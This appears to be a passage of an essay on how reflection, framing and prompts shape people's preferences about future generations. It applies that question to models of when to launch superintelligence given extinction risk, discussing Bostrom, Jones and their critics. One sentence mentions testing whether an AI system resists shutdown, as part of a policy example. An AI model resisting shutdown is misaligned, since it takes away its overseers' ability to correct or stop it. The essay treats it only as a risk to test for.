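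Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back and repeated the whole procedure. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. More than half of these students had said beforehand that they could imagine having circular preferences, so they did not all start out convinced that cycles are wrong.

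The researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to check whether students changed their answers just because someone questioned them. The students made fewer than 2% of these pairs inconsistent, whereas they resolved the conflict in 46% of the conflicting pairs.

The improvement faded between sessions. Students averaged 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end, and 0.8 when they returned. Most of them saw different sums of money the second time, so they may have remembered the lesson without working out what it implied for the new amounts. Still, it would be awkward to base a policy meant to last decades on preferences that need coaching every few weeks.

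The students' revisions made them more consistent but had no detectable effect on how cautious they were on average. Making people's preferences about the future coherent might likewise not help settle the dispute between Barnett and Habryka. If Ruth minds a massacre in 2100 and is indifferent to one in 2300, she can remove the tension by caring more about the second or less about the first.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students often chose differently when the diagram also showed things that might have happened to them but hadn't, and they kept doing so after several chances to revise. Perhaps they think that what might have happened matters, as do people who defend the usual answers to the Allais paradox by appealing to regret.

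Benjamin and colleagues, citing Railton among others, treat the revised choices as closer to what people would choose under ideal conditions. They admit this is an assumption. Preferences need not improve with every step toward those conditions, since someone who has learned half the facts can be further from her final view than she was before learning any.

### Philosophers under reflection

If practice in careful thinking made preferences firm, philosophers should have the firmest. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people from a runaway railway car means that one other person dies. They also chose between programmes to save people from a disease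 or a nuclear accident. In the disease case, 800 people would die if nobody acted. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

Half of the participants were told to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to a different description of the case. Although these instructions came close to revealing the manipulation, the wording and order of the cases changed their answers as much as those of the other participants. Philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Even philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had a stable opinion about them, did no better. According to Daily Nous'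 *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the effect of case order.

Many of the philosophers had spent years on such problems before the experiment, though they might have done better with an afternoon to answer instead of fifteen seconds. A choice about saving or losing hundreds of lives is also closer to the choice about superintelligence than a choice about an imaginary pension is. If "200 will be saved" and "600 will die" still produce different answers from people who have taught classes on the difference, two weeks of reading is unlikely to stop a referendum's wording from influencing Ruth's vote.

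The Cornell students saw their two conflicting answers together, while the philosophers had only general advice to think of other descriptions. People seem to correct an inconsistency much more readily when someone shows it to them than when they have to find it themselves.

### Speaking for people not yet born

Experiments in Japan come closer to the descendant argument. They are part of Future Design, a research programme led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo that looks for ways to represent later generations in present decisions. In a 2017 experiment by Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues, groups of three could take a larger payment or leave more money for the groups after them. Only 28% of groups chose to leave more, but 60% did when one member was assigned to speak for later generations.

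This is a large effect, but the person with that job was following instructions, and the other two may have given way to avoid an argument. The result is better evidence of what an advocate can achieve than of what the members already wanted. No one was assigned to speak for the side that would lose money. In a discussion of superintelligence, one member could speak for a great-granddaughter and another for a patient who will die during the delay. We don't know which of them would persuade the group.

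Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo later tried a version without an advocate. Each participant first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would ask the present generation to do, then returned to their own position and made the real choice. This made people less likely to take the larger payment when little was left for later generations. The method resembles Rawls's because the participant makes the demand that conflicts with their own choice.

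Researchers have also tried Future Design outside the laboratory. In 2015, residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, met to plan for the year 2060. Some groups spoke as themselves, and others imagined they were living in the town in 2060. The two sides then negotiated. Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues found that more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the imagined future residents. When researchers interviewed participants about six months later, some said they could still look at a question from both points of view.

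That is encouraging for anyone who hopes the shift will last, but people who attend evening workshops like this one may be unusually open to such a shift, and they knew what the organisers hoped for. Many of the town's children will also still be alive in 2060. The exercise therefore tests concern only for the nearest generations, whom people like Ruth, who loves her grandson, already have a reason to care about. It doesn't show whether people would speak up as readily for a generation they could never meet.

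### Legacies and letters to children

Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) asked half of a group of 312 Americans to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. The essay writers then reported more concern about the environment than the other half, and promised more of a possible $10 bonus to a tree-planting charity.

A much larger study, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), found a much smaller effect. It tested eleven ways of increasing support for action on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later. The letter raised support for climate policies more than any other method, but only by 2.6%. The researchers also gave people a tedious task that paid for trees to be planted. Neither the letter nor any other method led people to do more of the task, and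 several led them to do less.

Thinking about children may influence people more when their child is present. In an experiment by Helena Fornwagner and Oliver Hauser (2022), parents received €69 and could spend any part of it on planting trees. They gave 82% on average, and being watched changed their behaviour most when the observer was their own child. The child may have reminded them whom the trees were for. Or they may not have wanted to look mean in front of their child, which is also a real motive but gives them no reason to care about people born after that child's death.

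All these prompts encourage concern for the future. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group to write to a parent with dementia and then say how quickly medical research should move. The researchers didn't need such a group because they wanted to increase concern for the environment. Without one, though, we can't tell whether reflection leads people to favour their descendants or whichever relative they have just been thinking about. The same uncertainty applies to the one-paragraph reminder of the long term that changed so many answers in Schubert's study.

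### Finding a preference or creating one

When a prompt changes Ruth's answer, she may have discovered a preference she already had, or the prompt may have given her a new one. Economists who treat revised choices as the true ones usually assume the preference was already there. Savage thought he had been mistaken about what he preferred, which suggests a discovery. But he was also committed to a theory that his first answers contradicted, and someone without that commitment would not have had the same reason to revise. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden defend his reasoning against the charge that people can't reason their way to consistency at all, but deny that it shows economists can identify the hidden preferences of people who choose inconsistently.

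A lasting change in someone's preferences may be the start of a new preference rather than the discovery of one they already had. Even brief conversations can have lasting effects. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that canvassers in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people by talking with voters for about ten minutes and asking them to recall being judged for being different, and that the effect was still there three months later. Advertising and religious schooling can also have lasting effects, but we don't conclude that a child secretly held the beliefs of whichever school she attended. A change that soon fades is good evidence against a firm preference, while one that persists shows only that the preference is firm from then on.

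A new preference can deserve respect. Until she spent two weeks reading, Ruth had no opinion about waiting ten years, so in a sense she created that preference. But she heard both sides, knew what the reading was meant to do, and would approve of how she reached her view. The official who dwells on bribes would not approve of how he reached his, at least not beforehand. A better test than whether people held a preference all along is therefore whether they endorse what influenced it once they understand that influence. Researchers could easily apply this test by showing participants the text that another group had read, telling them how it had affected that group, and asking whether they wanted to change their own answers.

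When reflection creates preferences, the danger for a government is that whoever chooses the reading materials helps shape those preferences. If Ruth already had a hidden preference about the year 2300, a fair reading list could bring it out, though a biased one might obscure it. If she has none, even a fair list partly determines what she comes to want, and people who disagree about superintelligence will also disagree about which list is fair.

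### An experiment on the descendant argument

Researchers could test the argument from descendants directly. The danger would have to come after everyone the participants know has died, so that the later links in the chain matter. For example, participants might consider a technology that would cure Alzheimer's disease now but carry a 5% chance of killing everyone alive in 2200. Waiting ten years would remove the risk, but everyone with the disease in the meantime would go without the cure.

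One group would choose without further reading. A second would read the descendant argument, with a story that follows one family down to a girl who dies in 2200. A third would read the argument from ailing parents, with a story about a woman who dies in the ninth year of the delay. Two more groups would read both, in opposite orders. Before the experiment, other readers would rate the stories for vividness and sadness, and the researchers would rewrite them until the scores matched. The researchers would need about 520 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in support for waiting from 50% to 60%, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

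Researchers who study how reflection changes these preferences should pre-register the study by publishing their predictions and method of analysis before they collect data. Otherwise they could look through dozens of comparisons and report the one that suits them. Participants would say which steps of an argument they accepted before they saw where it led. If their choice conflicted with those steps, they could change the choice, reject a step or leave the conflict unresolved, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

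A second question would check whether the argument itself had changed people's minds. It would describe a technology that makes everyone in 2200 infertile but does them no other harm. The descendant argument gives no reason to oppose this technology, so if the text about the girl raised opposition to both technologies equally, it probably worked by making people feel warmer towards humanity in general.

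Six months later, the researchers would ask everyone again without showing them either text, and would count how many people gave the same answer twice. Suppose that half of the people who read nothing favour waiting. If 65% favour it after the story of the girl and 35% after the story of the mother, and both groups are back at 50% six months later, the stories had only a temporary effect. If 65% of those who read both stories favour waiting, in either order, and nearly all of them give the same answer at the retest, Habryka's side would have the kind of evidence that Barnett asked for. If 65% favour waiting when the girl comes last but only 40% when she comes first, a government could get either answer by choosing the order of the stories.

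## What a decision about AI needs from preferences

A government will have to make some decisions about AI before anyone runs such an experiment. It can make them even if its citizens can't rank every possible future. Ruth's wish that nobody kill her grandson is enough to settle some questions, but others depend on numbers she has never had to think about.

### Choosing with an incomplete ranking

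Suppose Ruth is sure that the end of humanity would be a loss between 10 and 100 points on top of the deaths of everyone she knows, but has no view on where in that range it falls. As in the earlier example, the highest risk she would accept for a cure worth 10 points is then between 5% and about 9%.

A government can still use her preferences by rejecting any option that ranks below another on every ranking she hasn't ruled out. If the risk is 3%, launching superintelligence ranks above a ban on all of them, and if the risk is 20%, a ban ranks above launching. At 7%, launching ranks higher on some and a ban on others, so this rule rejects neither.

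Ruth isn't indifferent between launching and banning at 7%. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for indifference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If the two options were equally good, any small improvement to the launch would make it the better one. But if the launch also came with a free holiday for every survivor, Ruth still couldn't choose between them.

The economist Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that people in this position keep to the status quo until something beats it on every estimate they take seriously. With AI, the status quo is hard to define. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so stopping them would be a change. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and launching it would be a much bigger change. So at a risk of 7%, whoever defines the status quo would make the decision.

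A government can also go wrong by taking several steps that each look acceptable. Suppose it plans a launch with thorough safety tests, gives that up for a ten-year pause, and then, under industry pressure, gives up the pause for a launch without the tests. If Ruth can't rank the pause against either launch, neither step goes against her preferences. Yet the government ends up with a launch she thinks is worse than the one it first planned. It can avoid this by remembering which options it has turned down and not choosing anything she thinks is worse than one of them.

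### How much each decision demands

A law might require companies to test whether an AI system resists shutdown. If the tests cost little and delay no cure, preferring a lower risk that everyone dies is enough reason for Ruth to support the law. It doesn't matter how strong that preference is, or whether she is thinking of herself, her grandson or the year 3000. People with Barnett's values and people with Habryka's could both support the law.

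Choosing how long to pause requires much more from preferences, because people die during the wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year pause would lead to up to 62 million more deaths, or about 0.8% of the world's population, if superintelligence would have prevented them all. Someone who thinks extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths should want another year only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If she thinks extinction is ten times as bad, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough.

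Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1.8 in the second, and so on. The first person would want to end the pause after about ten years, and the second person after just over thirty. Both would tell a pollster that they favour a pause, so a government can't learn from poll support how long the pause should last.

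A test that delays the launch by a week could lead to 1.2 million deaths. But if it lowers the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average, without counting later generations. The benefit is so much larger than the loss that a government doesn't need to know exactly how people would trade one against the other.

A permanent ban is the hardest case, because Ruth would have to compare a future in which people keep dying at about 80 with one in which they might live for centuries. She would have to make that comparison for every later generation as well as her own. She might also have to decide whether machines could be acceptable successors to humans.

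### Bostrom's models

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out an exchange rate from the interests of people now alive. In the simplest model, the only options are to launch at once or never. Let *L*0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, *L*1 the number they would have after a successful launch, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases average remaining life if

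(1 − *p*) × *L*1 > *L*0.

Bostrom sets *L*0 at 40 years, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. For *L*1 he imagines that medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. Since 40 is about 3% of 1,400, launching lengthens lives on average as long as the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

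His fuller models let the government wait while safety research continues. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Before the launch, everyone in the model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years of life. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year of research would reduce it by a little under 2 percentage points. But the people who die that year would lose their chance at a much longer life, and that loss slightly outweighs the reduction in risk. The best time to launch in the model is therefore after eight months.

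Bostrom then adds pure time preference and diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launch if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The last row also assumes that the discount rate is 3% and that life after the launch is twice as good as life now.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
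|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | no wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With diminishing returns | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the second row, discounting favours a longer wait because most of the extra years lie far in the future, while the risk of dying in the launch comes soon. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour hurrying, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

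Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He would move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers could then study the actual system and each month of safety work would achieve the most. He cautions that the models alone don't justify any particular policy, since a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects.

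The recommended risks remain high. With diminishing returns and an initial risk of 50%, people would launch the AI after 8.4 years, with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

Part of this haste comes from a simplification. People have 40 years left on average, which the model represents as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The world's actual rate is about 0.8%, mainly because most people are young and will die much later. With the actual rate, an initial risk of 20% would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months, even if people cared only about their own survival.

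### Adding a value for humanity's future

One way to include the preferences about later generations that Bostrom leaves out is to suppose that each person values humanity's continuing as much as *C* extra years of their own life, whether or not they live to see it. A successful launch is then worth *L*1 + *C* to them, and never launching is worth *L*0 + *C*. The highest acceptable risk becomes

*p** = 1 − (*L*0 + *C*)/(*L*1 + *C*).

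If *C* is 1,400, humanity's future matters as much to Ruth as her entire extended life. The following table shows how much difference the value of *C* makes. The last column applies the same idea to Bostrom's simplest waiting model, with his death rate and a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| *C*, in years of life | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
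| 0 | 97% | 8 months |
| 1,400 | 49% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 12% | 24 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 51 years |

These values of *C* are invented, and the calculations assume humanity will certainly continue without superintelligence. The middle column also treats the choice as now or never, which overstates the risk people would accept if they could wait. Someone whose *C* is 10,000 would accept a 5% risk if she had no other chance at a longer life. If research removed a tenth of that risk each year, she would rather wait seven years.

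A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reached a similar result in a different way, by recalculating the waiting times for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With the same 20% risk and rate of progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would have fallen to about 6%. Those people could still expect to live 1,008 years on average, instead of 1,120.

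So the policy depends heavily on *C*, which is probably the number people are least able to give. Ruth can imagine 20 more years with her grandson, but she has never traded any part of her life for humanity's survival after her death. If every year counts the same and she has 40 left, a *C* of 10,000 implies that she would die today to lower the chance of later extinction by 0.4 percentage points. Very few people know whether they would do that, and many would refuse. Others might consider it for a reduction of 10 percentage points, which implies a *C* of only 400.

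Even a *C* of 400 could matter a great deal, because people may not value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Another reader observed that most people show no interest in living for centuries, and some find the idea repellent. To Ruth, the longer life might be worth only 200 ordinary years. Her limit would then be 80% if she doesn't care about humanity's future, and 27% if her *C* is 400. If the longer life is worth only 20 years more to her than the 40, a *C* of 100 lowers her limit from 33% to about 13%. Ruth would therefore have to compare the value of two unfamiliar things, a very long life and humanity's future.

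### What the critics say

Kulveit and Habryka both complained that Bostrom leaves out things people want, and *C* is a rough way to include one of them. Habryka also thinks the choice of moral theory settles the answer in advance, and he called the rest "fancy dress-up work". If only the living count and only AI can save them from ageing, almost any gamble will look worthwhile.

If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argues, they would have risked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The formula supports his point, since it implies that a medieval king whose subjects had 40 years left should have tried a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. No king had good reason to believe in such a potion, but we can be glad that none of them found one, because we would probably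 not exist if they had used it. If his subjects had cared about humanity's future even as much as about 100 years of their own lives, the highest acceptable risk of death would have been about 91%, and the king should have refused.

Bostrom, who doesn't fully accept the new paper's view himself, pointed out that his earlier papers took the impersonal perspective, which governments follow even less than this one. Habryka replied that the new paper repeatedly moves from "if this view is right" to unconditional advice. Haggstrom made a similar criticism and held Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for developing AI quickly, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

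The reader who recalculated the waiting times also pointed to a footnote that allows *p* to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. On that reading, a 97% risk of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader thinks nearly everyone would find the certain killing abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the certain killing leaves survivors who can rebuild.

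With *C* at 1,400, the second deal is worth 1,442 years to the average person, almost the same as never launching, while the first is worth only 84. Bostrom replied that a rise in life expectancy in the simplest model doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that a lottery leaves some people with far more life than others even if everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to think the second deal is worse than the model suggests, but they don't address the reader's other point, that losing everyone is worse than losing 97%. Schubert's participants mostly agreed that total extinction is the worst outcome.

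The same reader worried that a government which cares only about the living would never launch. If the model's best wait is three years, it might still be three years when officials run the model again a year later. If research is working, though, the risk will have fallen by then and the remaining wait will be shorter. But Bostrom describes two ways the launch could still be postponed indefinitely. People may put off a frightening step each time the date arrives, or the decision may always belong to people who are neither old nor ill and so risk less by waiting.

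### Income, growth and a longer life

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. How long should society keep using it before switching it off for good?

In his calculation, a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that growth adds. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop accepting the risk when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% risk of death is then as bad as losing the 10% that growth adds.

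How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, and humanity would have a one in three chance of dying out. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, in line with many estimates, society should stop after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. People would have to know a good deal about their own attitude to wealth before a government could choose between these options.

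According to the summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also lowers death rates. A second car may add little to a rich person's life, but another healthy decade is still valuable. People who would refuse a risk of extinction for higher incomes might therefore accept the same risk for a cure for ageing.

Jones's later work on spending, which counts only existing lives, relies less on preferences. He values lives as American policymakers do, and he also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending could be reasonable. The right amount still depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

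### Whose attitude to risk counts

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. Like Jones, they find that the answer depends on whether well-being can keep rising with wealth without limit. If it can't, which they think is more realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all.

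They warn that nobody knows how to combine real people's attitudes to risk into the planner's. Economists usually infer those attitudes from choices about income, but Ruth might take risks with her savings that she wouldn't take with extinction. Her willingness to risk her own death is no better guide. If a billion people each take a separate 10% risk of dying, about 900 million will almost certainly survive, and they can have children. If all of humanity takes a single 10% risk together, there is a 10% chance that nobody survives. Ruth's own risk of dying is the same in both cases, but she can accept the first and refuse the second without contradicting herself.

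Growiec and Prettner suggest that a planner who shares this extra fear of extinction could discount the future more. That seems to miss Ruth's worry, because she wants the loss of everyone to count for more, as it does in the formula with *C*. A higher discount rate instead makes growth in the next few years count for more relative to an extinction in 2200, so it could lead the planner to accept a later catastrophe.

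Even a good survey of people's values would leave the government to decide how to combine them. Suppose a hundred citizens face a now-or-never choice about a launch with a 50% risk. Sixty don't care about humanity's future at all, and the other forty have a *C* of 100,000. In a vote, the launch goes ahead, because the sixty would accept any risk up to 97%. If the government averages everyone's values instead, *C* is 40,000 and the highest acceptable risk is about 3%, so the launch is rejected. Averaging takes account of how much people care, but it gives enormous power to anyone who claims to care a great deal, and officials can't check whether such claims are true.

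Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks only for the consent of a solid majority of the world, because requiring everyone's would amount to a ban. Kulveit raises a similar objection to Bostrom's comparison of launching superintelligence to risky surgery, since a patient's own wishes decide whether surgeons operate. Bostrom agrees that the patient presumably has the final say, but thinks an analysis of the trade-offs could still help the patient choose. He also doubts that any ideal process would settle the matter for AI.

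Very few people may make the actual decision. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be political leaders or the heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they fear extinction less than most people do, and who may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. These leaders could take a gamble on humanity's behalf that the average person would refuse.

### When the danger is near

Herd thinks that people who warn about AI should avoid these difficulties by talking about the near future, because arguments about distant generations won't move most people. He has noticed that many people who dismiss the danger believe advanced AI won't arrive in their lifetimes. If they came to expect it soon, they could object simply because they don't want to die.

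He is right about many decisions. A selfish person has good reason to support a cheap safety test, and Jones's calculations suggest that she should also support expensive research. When the initial risk is 20% and research lowers it quickly enough, counting only people alive today can justify a pause of about ten years. None of these decisions requires knowing what people prefer for the long-term future.

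But the same concern for one's own life can favour speed. Suppose again that the risk is 20% and would be 18% after another year of research. Ruth's mother, at 88, has perhaps a one in ten chance of dying during that year, which lowers her chance of a cure by about 8 percentage points, while the research raises it by less than 2. Ruth's grandson has far less than a one in a thousand chance of dying, so he is better off waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues more generally that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Self-interest therefore favours speed for some citizens and delay for others, and love for an ailing parent can lead a healthy person to favour speed too.

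Self-interest also stops being a reason to wait when the risk is low. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of research removes only half a percentage point, while an average person loses about 0.8 points by waiting, so someone who cares only about herself should launch at once. Ruth would have a reason to wait only if she also cared about the people who would come later. A 5% chance of losing them could then justify several years' delay to her.

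In the comments under his post, Herd gave another case where the near-term argument fails. He said many people who think about AI expect rapid progress to improve the world for a few years, after which humanity will be dead or sadly obsolete. Ruth's mother could enjoy those few years in better health than she has had for decades, and die before anything went wrong. If nobody cared about what came afterwards, she would have no reason to refuse those years.
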